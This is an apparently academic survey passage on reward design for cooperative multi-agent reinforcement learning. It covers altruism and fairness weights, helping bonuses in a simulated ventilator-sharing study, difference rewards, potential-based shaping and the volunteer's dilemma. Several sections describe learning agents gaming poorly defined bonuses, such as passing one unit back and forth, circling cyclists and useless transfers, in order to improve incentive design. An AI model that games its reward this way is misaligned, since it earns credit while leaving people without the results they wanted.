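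In all ten of their runs, one agent did all the cleaning and the other did none, even though so many attempts failed that a second cleaner would have been useful. Wei and colleagues give the "lazy agent" problem as a reason not to train on the joint return alone. A lazy agent contributes little because the shared reward hides the effect of its own actions. When the team does well, the learning algorithm reinforces whatever the agent was doing, even if it was doing nothing. Once a teammate has learned to do the job, the idle agent receives a good reward, and its first clumsy attempts to help may well lower that reward.

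A lazy agent would earn more by working but has not learned this, unlike a free rider under egoistic reward, which gains by leaving the work to others.

The problem gets worse as the group gets larger. Suppose each agent's outcome varies randomly from round to round with a standard deviation of 10, for reasons unrelated to any help from its neighbour. In the 6-and-2 example with w = 1, sending a unit raises the sender's reward by 4, but the other three agents' outcomes add random variation with a standard deviation of about 17. The sender needs about 19 trials before the typical error in its average reward is as small as that gain. In a group of 100, it needs about 620 trials.

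Lowering w does not fix this. At w = 0.5 the random variation halves, but the gain from helping shrinks from 4 to 1, and the number of trials in the group of four rises to 75. A lower weight does make it easier for an agent to learn actions that benefit itself. For learning to help, leaving out agents that the sender cannot affect works better. If a tower can send resources to only three neighbours, including the outcomes of 96 others in its reward is not useful. Wei and colleagues similarly say that their own method learns more slowly when others' rewards have almost no connection with what an agent does. HIVEX is the extreme case, because no agent could influence its collective reward.

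### Combining altruism with fairness

The reward in the last row of Wei and colleagues' table has two settings. The selfishness coefficient α is the weight on the agent's own outcome, with 1 − α on its partner's. The fairness coefficient ρ controls how much an uneven division counts against the pair. For two agents with positive outcomes, the formula is

(α × ownᵖ + (1 − α) × partnerᵖ)^(1/p), with p = ρ.

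At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. Lower values penalise uneven outcomes more. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup, so each agent gave its partner more than twice the weight it gave itself. If both agents have 5, each scores 5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the richer agent scores 0.02 and the poorer one 1.7, although the total is the same. Both agents therefore have a strong reason to even out the split, especially the richer one.

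The formula uses the rewards each agent receives over the rest of the episode, whereas ordinary inequity aversion uses the rewards each has received so far. This difference matters in Cleanup because the rewards from cleaning come later.

Wei and colleagues varied α and ρ one at a time. As α fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents cleaned more. Changing ρ hardly affected the amount of cleaning but did affect how evenly the agents divided it. When α was very small, the agents were too altruistic, and equality in both rewards and work collapsed again.

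These results come from pairs of agents, so each agent had only one partner to leave the work to. In Harvest, where every method already gave fairly equal rewards, fairness made less difference than altruism.

### Judging others' outcomes without seeing their rewards

All these formulas need the other agents' outcomes. In a simulation, the designer can look them up. But as Mohamed and colleagues point out, self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

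Their solution is for each agent to estimate other agents' rewards from its own experience. An agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same predictor on another agent's observations and actions. If it has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it predicts a reward of 1 for any agent that eats one. The agents still receive each other's observations and actions during training, so the method does not keep these private.

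Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents in their version of Cleanup, with eight runs for each method. In the most productive groups, agents saw the others' true rewards and gained whenever the others' average rose. They collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. When agents used estimates of the others' rewards and were averse to inequity, they collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

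Mohamed and colleagues compared the groups using Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean that drops towards zero when any agent has nothing. It was 70 for the more productive group and 270 for the more equal one. A designer who accepts that measure would prefer the more equal group, even with 12 per cent fewer apples.

The estimates alone do not explain the fairer division. When Mohamed and colleagues put the same estimates into a reward based on the others' average, the agents split into eaters and cleaners again. The group with the fairer division had both inequity aversion and a look-ahead, which adds a prediction of what each agent will earn later. Without a look-ahead, a cleaner appears much worse off than an agent that is eating, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents that saw true rewards, had no look-ahead and were strongly averse to being ahead of others stopped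 eating altogether.

When each agent could see only the part of the map around itself, the look-ahead's predictions became misleading and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Giving the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation.

The method works best when all agents value the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. The poorest agent was still better off than under true rewards, and the total was similar, but no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. This is a serious gap in a system that allocates scarce resources, because an agent that judges a neighbour's shortfall by its own needs will send too little to a neighbour that needs more.

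Getting agents to take turns was even harder. In a game called Escape Room, at least three of five agents have to pull a lever, for a reward of −1 each, so that the others can leave and receive a reward of 10. With every method that solved the game, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a running record of past returns and used it to discount the gains of any agent that had been ahead. The agents began to share the job of pulling the lever, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total reward.

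### A weight taken from human guilt

Designers usually find the weight w by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead tried to measure a suitable weight in people. They used data from an experiment in which 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. After a partner's bad result, a participant's happiness fell further if the participant had made the choice than if the partner had. Mehta and Shah estimated this extra drop at 1.118.

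They then trained two agents to take turns choosing for both. If the agent in charge picked the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payment, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall. This guilt penalty is narrower than the weighted formula because it applies only to harm that follows from an agent's own gamble. A neighbour that keeps its unit in the 6-and-2 example would incur no penalty.

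Agents with no guilt penalty chose the safe option 10 per cent of the time. A weight of 0.5 raised that to 15 per cent, a weight of 1 to 40 per cent, and the measured weight to 46 per cent. Humans chose it 48 per cent of the time.

The match is weak evidence. The standard error of the measured weight was 7.39, more than six times the weight, and Mehta and Shah report a p-value of 0.44. The data are therefore compatible with no guilt effect or with a much larger one. Each weight also had only one training run. The units differ too, because the regression measures happiness points per bad result, while the agents' penalty multiplies a sum of money, so 1.118 in one need not correspond to 1.118 in the other. Since the safe-choice rate rose with every increase in the weight, an ordinary search would have found a value that fits at least as well.

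Matching human choices is also a different goal from raising group welfare. Mehta and Shah report welfare of 22.7 without guilt and 18.4 with the measured weight. They appear to have added up the agents' rewards after subtracting the guilt penalties, so part of that drop comes from the penalties, which are only a training signal.

### When altruists do worse than egoists

More altruism can leave a group worse off, even when agents have perfect information and no trouble learning. Suppose two agents share a depot that costs 3 to run and split the cost equally. Another depot is just as good and costs 1. If one agent moves there alone, it pays 1 and the other pays the full 3.

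An egoistic agent moves because that lowers its cost from 1.5 to 1. The other then follows because its cost drops from 3 to 0.5, and the pair ends up with a total cost of 1. An agent with w = 0.5 compares 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for staying with 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 for moving. It stays because moving would double its partner's cost. The partner does the same, so their total cost remains 3. This happens at any w above 1/3, including w = 1. Both agents would be better off if they moved together, but neither can bring that about alone.

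The example is a small case of a result in Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. Their altruism parameter is the same as w. They calculated the price of anarchy, which measures how bad the worst equilibrium can be compared with the best possible outcome, for several kinds of game.

| Kind of game | Price of anarchy at w = 0 | As w approaches 1 |
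|---|---|---|
| Players choose sets of resources that get slower in proportion to use | 2.5 | 3 |
| n players split the fixed costs of what they use | n | no upper limit |
| Players add resources with diminishing returns to the group | 2 | 2 |
| Each player picks one resource from the same list, which gets slower with use | 1.33 | 1 |

The figures in the last row hold when players do not choose at random. Chen and colleagues explain the increases by the fact that one player's move can affect many others. An altruistic player cares about those effects, so it accepts some situations that an egoist would leave. More situations therefore become equilibria, including some bad ones. The best equilibrium also tends to improve. In the first kind of game, Chen and colleagues' upper limit on its cost falls from twice the optimum to the optimum as w goes from 0 to 1.

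These are worst cases, and they give little indication of how often learning agents would end up there. Agents that explore at random might find the cheap depot together by chance. But a designer who raises w should train from several starting points and check the worst run as well as the average.

Mixing altruistic and selfish agents carries a further risk. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied road networks in which some drivers, such as benevolent self-driving cars, are completely altruistic and the rest are completely selfish. In the class of networks he analysed, the worst-case harm from adding altruists was greater than the worst-case harm from selfishness alone. This potential harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears when nearly all of it is selfish or nearly all is altruistic.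 An operator who gradually replaces selfish agents with altruistic ones would therefore pass through the mix with the greatest potential harm. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, later examined when altruists are guaranteed to reduce congestion in the same type of network.

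## Choosing what a helping bonus pays for

A weight on other agents' outcomes rewards an agent for anything that benefits them. A helping bonus is narrower because the designer must define help. It can reward the act of giving, the amount given, the part of a shortfall that a transfer fills, or the change in group welfare that the agent caused. Agents learn to do whatever earns the bonus, so a loose definition leads to transfers that help no one.

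### Four formulas for the same transfer

Let x be the amount an agent sends, S the recipient's shortfall just before the transfer arrives (0 if it has enough), b the size of the bonus and G group welfare. The four formulas are:

- **Act of giving:** b if x is above 0, otherwise 0
- **Amount given:** b × x
- **Shortfall filled:** b × the smaller of x and S
- **Change in group welfare:** G with the agent's transfer − G without it

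The first three are added to an egoistic reward. The fourth already counts what the sender gives up, so it can serve as the agent's whole reward. The table applies them to the 6-and-2 example with b = 3 and shows what a sender earns after subtracting its loss of 2.

| Basis | First unit to the agent in need | Second unit to the same agent | Unit to an agent with no shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of giving | +1 | +1 | +1 |
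| Amount given | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Shortfall filled | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Change in group welfare | +4 | −2 | −2 |

The first two rows match only because every transfer here is one whole unit. If agents can send less, an agent paid for the act can split its unit into ten transfers of 0.1 and collect 30 instead of 3. Paying by amount removes that trick, but it still pays as much for a useless unit as for a needed one. (Siedler's tower bonus was a fixed sum for an act, but only for the first transfer that helped the caller.)

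A bonus for filling the recipient's shortfall avoids rewarding useless units, at least when transfers arrive one at a time. If three arrive together and the program measures the shortfall before adding any of them, all three senders receive the bonus even if only one unit was missing. The bonus also doesn't depend on how much the unit is worth to the recipient. If it were worth only 1, sending it would lower group welfare by 1 and still earn the sender +1.

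### Cities that share ventilators

Ballhaus and Narain (2026) tried the second and third bases in a simulated pandemic in *Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Pandemic Resource Allocation*, a student project for a Stanford course. The footer says 2025, but Stanford lists Alex Nam as the project's mentor, and Nam was on the staff of *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) but not in 2025, so the project dates from spring 2026.

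In the default version, four cities each go through a 180-day epidemic. Each has a 30-day surge in which the disease spreads twice as fast, and the surges come at different times, so a city with spare ventilators can help one that is overwhelmed. Every week, each city decides what fraction of its ventilators to keep and what fraction to send to each of the others. Its egoistic reward falls with each death in the city and each day a patient goes without a ventilator.

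The first bonus rewarded gross giving. A city's bonus was a weight times the number of ventilators it delivered times the recipient's infection rate, whether or not the recipient was short of ventilators. Deaths rose from 232,000 to 280,000 as the weight went from 0 to 5, and even the smallest weight did harm. Ballhaus and Narain explain that the agents were already sending too much, and the bonus rewarded them for sending more. They suspect that the learning method tended towards a nearly even split of the stock, which with four cities means giving away three quarters of it every week.

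The second bonus rewarded a city only up to the recipient's shortfall, which was the number of its patients who needed a ventilator minus the number of ventilators it had in stock. The printed formula turns negative when the recipient has a surplus, even if no city sends anything, so the program presumably treats a surplus as zero shortfall. Ballhaus and Narain also let each city see the others' hospital load and stock.

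Both kinds of learner had fewer deaths with the bonus and the extra information than without them. The reduction was 4.1 per cent for cities that learned independently, each from its own reward, and 3.7 per cent for cities that could also send each other thank-you tokens. In a longer test with five runs instead of three, the reductions were 5.4 and 6.3 per cent respectively. Inequality between cities, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 means equal outcomes), roughly halved. In the shorter test, it fell from 0.109 to 0.055 for the independent learners.

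The same bonus made two other kinds of learner worse. One group already learned from the sum of all the cities' rewards, and its deaths rose by 5 per cent. The bonus probably rewarded this group twice for the same help. A collective reward already credits a transfer with its full effect, so adding a bonus makes transfers look better than they are. Ballhaus and Narain call the bonus redundant for this group, but a redundant bonus would do no harm. In the longer test, the group's transfers came to 7.0 million, compared with 5.2 million for the independent learners.

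The other group used deep Q-learning, an older method that here could choose only among a few preset transfer levels. Without a bonus, it hoarded ventilators and had the fewest deaths of any trained group. With the bonus, its transfers rose from 1.48 million to 8.85 million, many of them to cities that didn't need ventilators, and it had the most deaths.

Ballhaus and Narain chose a weight of 1 after trying 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. There were 226,409 deaths at a weight of 1, and between 230,600 and 232,500 at every other weight, including 0. But they trained only once at each weight, so the lower count at 1 could be luck.

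### Why the cities also had to see the need

Showing the cities each other's hospital load and stock, without a helping bonus, raised deaths by 2 to 4 per cent. An agent with an egoistic reward gains nothing from knowing that another city is short of stock, so it has to learn to ignore the extra numbers.

A bonus for helping is less effective when the agent lacks the information to tell who needs help, because it has to treat situations that look the same to it in the same way. Suppose two cities have the same infection rate and 20 patients each who need a ventilator, but one city has 10 ventilators and the other has 30. A helper that sees only infection rates can't tell which city is short. If it sends 10 ventilators to one at random, it fills a shortfall of 5 on average. If it can also see the stocks, it fills the full shortfall of 10 and earns twice the bonus it would get on average by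 guessing.

Ballhaus and Narain conclude that the bonus and the information are both necessary. That is plausible, but they never tested the shortfall bonus with needs hidden. The bonus that failed with needs hidden was the one for gross giving, which rewards useless transfers regardless of what the agents can see. The cities also know which week it is, and the surges come in a fixed order, so the agents might have learned from the calendar alone when each city tends to run short.

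### Cities that learned to share and still lost to hoarders

Ballhaus and Narain then added vaccines and protective equipment. They compared the trained cities with two fixed rules: sending resources in proportion to need, using full information about every city, and never sending anything.

| Policy, with three resources | Deaths | Gini coefficient | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send in proportion to need | 156,827 | 0.037 | 5.96 million |
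| Never transfer | 177,903 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Deep Q-learning, no bonus | 185,595 | 0.086 | 1.22 million |
| Shortfall bonus with tokens | 198,293 | 0.070 | 4.93 million |
| Shortfall bonus without tokens | 204,283 | 0.069 | 5.16 million |

The best agents trained to share did learn to help, but they had 11 per cent more deaths than cities that never shared, and they were no more equal.

The earlier reductions of 4 to 6 per cent are real, but they were measured against a weak baseline. Ballhaus and Narain call the baseline agents selfish because of their reward, yet those agents were scattering ventilators among the other cities. With the bonus, agents learned to choose recipients better. Any study of helping should include a comparison with a policy of no transfers, which would have been a harder baseline to beat here.

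The proportional rule had 12 per cent fewer deaths than hoarding, so sharing itself was not the problem. Ballhaus and Narain say the agents failed to match that rule because it used global information. That explanation does not fit well with their own set-up, in which every city could see the others' infections, hospital load and stock. The cities did lack coordination, because they all chose at the same time. The bonus may also have discouraged cities from sending ventilators before a surge, since a ventilator that arrives a week early fills no shortfall and earns no bonus.

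Sharing did far worse relative to hoarding when 30 per cent of every transfer was lost in transit. Hoarding still gave 177,903 deaths, because it involves no transfers. Deaths under the proportional rule rose to 216,021. They reached about 302,000 in the Q-learning cities and about 339,000 in the other trained cities, nearly twice the figure for hoarding. The bonus rewarded cities for units that arrived but did not penalise them for units lost on the way, and a unit that cities pass on in four successive weeks has only a 24 per cent chance of surviving all four trips.

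With three resources, Ballhaus and Narain's method did worse than hoarding even when nothing was lost in transfer, although they present the 30 per cent loss as the point where it stops working. Adding that loss only made the proportional rule do worse than hoarding too.

### Thank-you tokens and the city that collected them

The best group trained to share uses tokens from an existing method for letting agents reward each other. A city that receives ventilators can send the giver a token, which adds a little to the giver's reward. Tokens exist only during training and don't affect the epidemic.

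The tokens ended up concentrated in one city. City 0, the first to surge, gained about 60 tokens net per episode, city 1 roughly broke even, and cities 2 and 3 each had a net loss of 25 to 35. Ballhaus and Narain explain that city 0 receives ventilators early from cities that have not yet surged. But under their own rule, a city pays tokens when it receives ventilators, so this should have left city 0 with a deficit. Its surplus would make more sense if it sent ventilators to the others in the months after its surge, although the token balances alone are not enough to confirm that.

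Ballhaus and Narain varied the value of a token 25-fold and found that deaths stayed between 198,000 and 207,000. They conclude that the tokens need no careful tuning, but the result would look much the same if the tokens hardly mattered. The group without tokens had 204,283 deaths, which is within that range, and deaths showed no clear pattern as the token value rose. They also state that all the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, but the interval for the default value, 196,952 to 199,634, lies entirely below two of the others.

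### Paying for the difference an agent made

The fourth basis comes from Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They named it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Researchers now usually call it the difference reward:

difference reward = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, except that this agent did nothing).

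In the 6-and-2 example, a neighbour that keeps its unit earns 0. If it is the only one to send, it takes the group from 0 to +4 and earns 4. If another neighbour has also sent a unit, it takes the group from +4 to +2 and earns −2. A third sender also earns −2.

The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action. When the agent changes its action, its reward and group welfare therefore change by the same amount, so it cannot gain at the group's expense. A fully collective reward (w = 1) also has this property, but the difference reward is easier to learn from. With four agents whose outcomes vary randomly by 10, a sender at w = 1 needed about 19 trials to notice a gain of 4. In the difference reward, that random variation appears in both terms and cancels, so one trial is enough.

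The difference reward also accounts for losses in transit. Suppose a unit is worth 2 to the sender and 2.5 to the recipient, and has a 30 per cent chance of disappearing on the way. Sending it changes both group welfare and the sender's difference reward by 0.7 × 2.5 − 2 = −0.25 on average. With a shortfall bonus of 3, the sender would instead gain 0.7 × 3 − 2 = +0.1 on average, so it would learn to send the unit despite the loss to the group.

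Wolpert and Tumer tested their reward on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which each of 168 agents picks one night a week to visit a bar. A night is less enjoyable when too few or too many agents come. A night with x agents is worth x × e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest when x is six. If all seven nights are equally important, the best arrangement is six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

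The experiment compared three rewards over 50 runs each. With the full group reward, the agents took 6,500 weeks to reach the best arrangement. With the difference reward, they reached it more than 30 times faster. When only one night counted, the group reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The third reward split each night's value equally among its guests, and under it the group did worse the longer it learned.

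Under the formula, a seventh guest on a good night lowers its value from 2.21 to 2.18. The difference reward for coming is therefore −0.03, slightly worse than the reward for staying on the crowded night, where one guest barely affects the value. An equal share of the good night's value is 0.31, while a share of the crowded night's is practically zero, so agents rewarded with equal shares keep moving to the good nights until those nights are overcrowded too. If the agents spread out evenly, with 24 guests a night, the week is worth 3.1 to the group instead of 13.2.

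The difference reward still doesn't settle which of three willing neighbours should send, because it creates the same incentives as w = 1. It can also fail when help works only if several neighbours give it. If the agent in need required at least two units, a lone sender would earn −2, so no neighbour would have an incentive to go first.

### Where the "what if" comes from

Calculating an agent's difference reward requires knowing what the outcome would have been without that agent. This is easy in the bar problem, because an agent that knows the attendance on its chosen night can subtract one and apply the formula again. In most systems, this outcome has to be simulated or estimated.

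*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fighting a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. After every step, the program replays the step without one agent's work and credits that agent with preventing the extra burning that results. The table gives the burn score (burning time averaged over the map, where lower is better) for four otherwise similar training schemes.

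| What the agent earns | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The group's result, the same for everyone | 26.6% |
| A reward for each cell it treats on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| A difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| A difference learned by a neural network | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight paired runs. The reward for activity near the fire resembles the students' bonus for sending ventilators to infected cities, but here it helped somewhat. This is probably because a wasted treatment in Moghaddasi's simulation uses up only the agent's time and, for aircraft, some water, whereas a ventilator sent to the wrong city is unavailable to a city that needs it.

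Both versions of a replay have to use the same random events. When Moghaddasi let the random events differ, the credit varied 934 times as much, and 47 per cent of the credits were negative, even though treating a cell can never make the fire worse.

The last row matters for designers who cannot replay their system. They often train a critic, a network that predicts the group's result, and use its predictions to calculate each agent's credit. Moghaddasi's critics explained over 90 per cent of the variation in the group's result, but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Accurate predictions of the group's result are therefore poor evidence that a critic assigns credit correctly.

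Replay has limits too. Two crews that treat the same cell in the same way both earn zero, because removing either one leaves the other's work in place. The replay also covers only one step, so a firebreak earns no immediate reward for fire it stops later. A difference reward for sharing ventilators would have to cover the following weeks to credit a city for stocking up a neighbour before the neighbour's surge.

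Researchers are now applying the idea to teams of language-model agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result after removing one agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Shapley values add up to the group's total, which is convenient for dividing real money, but they can reward waste. If two neighbours in the 6-and-2 example both send a unit, each adds 4 if it joins first and −2 if it joins second, so each gets the average, +1. The second sender would have got 0 by keeping its unit, so it learns to send a unit that lowers group welfare by 2.

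### Passing one unit back and forth

A bonus for giving rewards useless transfers and, worse, lets agents repeat the same one indefinitely. Suppose two neighbours have one spare unit between them and earn 3 for every unit sent. The first sends it to the second, which sends it back. Over 500 time steps they collect 1,500, and nobody is better off. Sending the unit to an agent in need would have raised group welfare but earned the bonus only once.

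Paying for the shortfall filled stops this exchange, since neither agent is short. It does not stop two agents that both need the unit from passing it back and forth, because every transfer fills one shortfall and opens another. Suppose the unit is worth 1 per time step to whichever agent holds it. If the first agent keeps it for 500 steps, it earns 500 and the other earns nothing. If they pass it back and forth, each holds it half the time and earns 250, plus 750 in bonuses. Group welfare is 500 either way, but passing the unit back and forth produces a very high number of total transfers, which Ballhaus and Narain use as a sign of cooperation.

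Single agents exploit bonuses in the same way. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe a simulated cyclist that earns extra for staying balanced and may learn to ride in circles instead of heading for its goal, and a soccer robot that gains more from touching the ball than from scoring. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how such added rewards assign credit than to how the learning algorithm does.

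### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it. For a move from situation s to situation s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, by which the learning algorithm multiplies a reward for each time step of delay.

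In the example of the two neighbours, suppose the potential is 3 when the second agent holds the unit and 0 when the first does, with γ = 0.9. Sending the unit over earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Sending it back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, or −2.7 after one step of discounting. The round trip therefore earns a total of 0, as does any other sequence that starts and ends at potential 0.

An ordinary helping bonus cannot be written as a difference in potential between two situations. Leaving discounting aside, if the bonus were 3 for moving from the first situation to the second and 3 for moving back, each situation would need a potential 3 higher than the other's, which is impossible.

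Potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that with several agents, it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that no other form of bonus can guarantee this in every game. A different bonus might preserve the equilibria of a particular game, but the designer would have to check.

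In a social dilemma, however, the designer wants to change the equilibrium. The only equilibrium in the 6-and-2 example under egoistic reward is for everyone to keep their units, and potential-based shaping preserves it. Suppose the potential is 3 while the agent in need has its unit, and returns to 0 when the episode ends. A neighbour that sends the unit gains 3 at once and loses 3 at the end. Its total is still −2, so it is better off keeping the unit. A helping bonus can therefore overcome egoistic reward only without the guarantee that equilibria are preserved.

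Shaping is more useful on top of a reward that already makes helping worthwhile, such as a collective or difference reward. There it can speed up learning without introducing exploits. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it has the same effect as giving the agents different initial estimates of how good each situation is. This changes how the agents explore and can lead them to a different equilibrium, though not necessarily a better one.

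When the agent in need can use two units together but not one alone, nobody sending and two neighbours sending are both equilibria under a difference reward. A potential that rises with each unit delivered gives a lone sender some immediate reward, so neighbours will try sending more often early in training. Two of them are then more likely to send at the same time and learn that sending together is rewarded.

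The potential can change during training, a case that earlier proofs did not cover and that Devlin and Kudenko address in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on their result to train cooperating agents with estimates of how much each one contributed. These estimates shift as the agents learn, so the method turns them into a potential instead of using them directly as rewards. An agent then gains reward when its estimated contribution rises and loses it when the estimate falls.

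## Choosing the size of the bonus and who can collect it

After deciding what a helping bonus rewards, a designer must set its size and choose who collects it when several agents help at once. Both choices matter in the 6-and-2 example because the agent in need can use only one unit and three neighbours could send it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed the game used earlier as a counterexample to Olson's claim. One volunteer is enough, but each player would rather someone else volunteered. Unlike many other social traps, the game has no choice that is best whatever the others do. Diekmann connects the outcome in which nobody volunteers with "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave action to one another.

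The three neighbours face this dilemma once they give some weight to other agents' outcomes. At w = 0.5, a neighbour's reward rises by 1 if it sends the unit itself, rises by 2 if another neighbour sends it, and stays the same if nobody does. At w = 1, a neighbour's reward no longer depends on which of them sends, since the group gains 4 whoever does. They still need to avoid all sending or all waiting.

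The 42 per cent chance that each neighbour sends at w = 1, when all three decide at the same moment, comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that each one sends. A neighbour's unit is useful only if the other two keep theirs, which happens with probability (1 − p)². At w = 1, sending therefore changes a neighbour's reward by

6(1 − p)² − 2

on average. In equilibrium neither option is better, so this is zero, which gives (1 − p)² = 1/3 and p = 0.42. The chance that nobody sends, (1 − p)³, is 19 per cent.

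With a shared probability p, the group's average gain is 6[1 − (1 − p)³] − 6p, which is highest, at 2.31, for this same p. The shortfall from the ideal gain of 4 therefore comes from poor coordination, and changing the neighbours' motives cannot remove it while they act at the same time and with the same probability.

Help fails more often when there are more potential helpers. With two neighbours at w = 1, nobody sends in 11 per cent of rounds. With ten, the figure is 30 per cent, and it approaches one third as the group grows. Each neighbour relies a little more on the others, and this outweighs the extra chances of help.

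People do not closely follow the theoretical prediction that they will volunteer less often when the cost is higher or the group is larger. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had laboratory participants play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of between 3 and about 100, with two ratios of cost to benefit. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew. Learning agents need not reach the mixed equilibrium either. Training can instead lead one agent to always help and the others to never help, much as one agent did all the cleaning in the pairs that Wei and colleagues trained.

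### A flat bonus attracts everyone or no one

Suppose the neighbours are purely selfish and every sender receives a bonus b. A sender earns b − 2 whatever the others do, so nobody sends if b is below 2, and all three send if it is above 2. When all three send, their losses from sending cancel the recipient's gain, so the group gains nothing either way. A flat bonus therefore cannot reliably get exactly one of three identical neighbours to help.

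A bonus works better when neighbours have different costs. If sending would cost three neighbours 1, 2 and 3, a bonus of 1.5 attracts only the first, and the group gains 5. A bonus of 2.5 also attracts the second, which cuts the gain to 3. But the designer has to know these costs, and the costs have to stay the same. If the first neighbour's cost rises to 1.6 in the next round, a bonus of 1.5 attracts no one.

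### One bonus for several senders

A designer can limit the total reward by offering one bonus per shortfall. If several neighbours send, the program picks one at random to receive the bonus, but they all bear the loss from sending. The towers' rule of rewarding only the first useful answer creates similar competition when two answers arrive together.

A neighbour that sends is certain to collect if the other two keep their units. It has a half chance if one of them sends and a one-third chance if both do. Its overall chance of collecting is

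(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) + p²/3 = (3 − 3p + p²)/3.

Egoistic neighbours are indifferent between sending and keeping when the average bonus equals the cost:

b(3 − 3p + p²)/3 = 2.

Solving this for p gives the following results.

| Bonus b | Chance that each neighbour sends | Nobody sends | Two or three send | Average group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 48% | 12% | 1.8 |
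| 3 | 0.38 | 24% | 33% | 2.29 |
| 3.14 | 0.42 | 19% | 38% | 2.31 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 5% | 70% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.5% | 92% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The best bonus, about 3.14, produces the same behaviour as w = 1. A bonus of 6 leaves the group no better off than no bonus, although it looks fair because it equals the full value of the help.

Because the neighbours compete for the bonus, they break even on average in equilibrium, so their total losses equal the total bonuses. The group's average gain is (6 − b) multiplied by the chance that at least one unit arrives. At b = 3, this is 3 × 0.76, or 2.29. At b = 6, the senders' losses cancel the entire benefit.

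The bonus does not have to be exact, because any value from 2.5 to 4 achieves more than three quarters of the best average gain. The best bonus also depends little on the number of neighbours. It is 3.0 with two neighbours and never exceeds 3.3, however many there are. Misjudging what the unit is worth, or what sending it costs, is more serious.

The group can do even better if the neighbours learn different roles in training. With a bonus between 2 and 4, it is also an equilibrium for one neighbour always to send while the others keep their units. The regular sender earns b − 2, but a second sender would lose overall, because its half of the bonus would be less than the 2 it loses by sending. With a bonus between 4 and 6, two regular senders can both profit. A bonus of about 3 is therefore sensible whether the neighbours settle into fixed roles or keep choosing at random.

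### Taking turns and seeing the answer

The waste disappears if the program gives each neighbour a turn and offers the bonus only to the one on duty. That neighbour then gives up exactly one unit for any bonus above 2. The group gains 4, and over many rounds the neighbours give up units equally often. A larger bonus does no extra harm because nobody else can compete for it. The agents need to observe whose turn it is, because agents with the same policy and otherwise identical observations have no other basis for acting differently.

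The neighbour whose turn it is may have nothing to send. Even if the turn cannot pass to another neighbour, turn-taking beats the best race's 2.31 as long as the neighbour on duty can help more than 58 per cent of the time. Letting the turn pass to the next neighbour gives a better result, provided the agent in need can wait.

Letting neighbours see when a call has been answered also works, if they act one after another. The first to act sends its unit and collects the bonus. The next sees that the shortfall is gone, so it would lose 2 and gain nothing by sending a unit too.

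Without a bonus, visibility can encourage agents to wait. At w = 0.5, each neighbour would rather another neighbour sent units. If they act in a fixed order, the first two hold back because they know the third will send. The group still gains 4, but the help comes late and always from the same agent. During a fire, the delay might do more harm than sending duplicate units would have.

Checking whether another neighbour has answered doesn't help when all three respond at once. The program can make each one wait a random number of time steps, from zero to nine, and check again before sending. Exactly one neighbour then sends in 85.5 per cent of rounds. The first response comes after about two time steps on average, and the group gains 3.7 on average, before any cost of the delay. Devices on a shared wireless network use random delays for a similar reason. The program has to impose the wait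 because an agent that wants to be first would never choose it.

### Needless calls and neglected reserves

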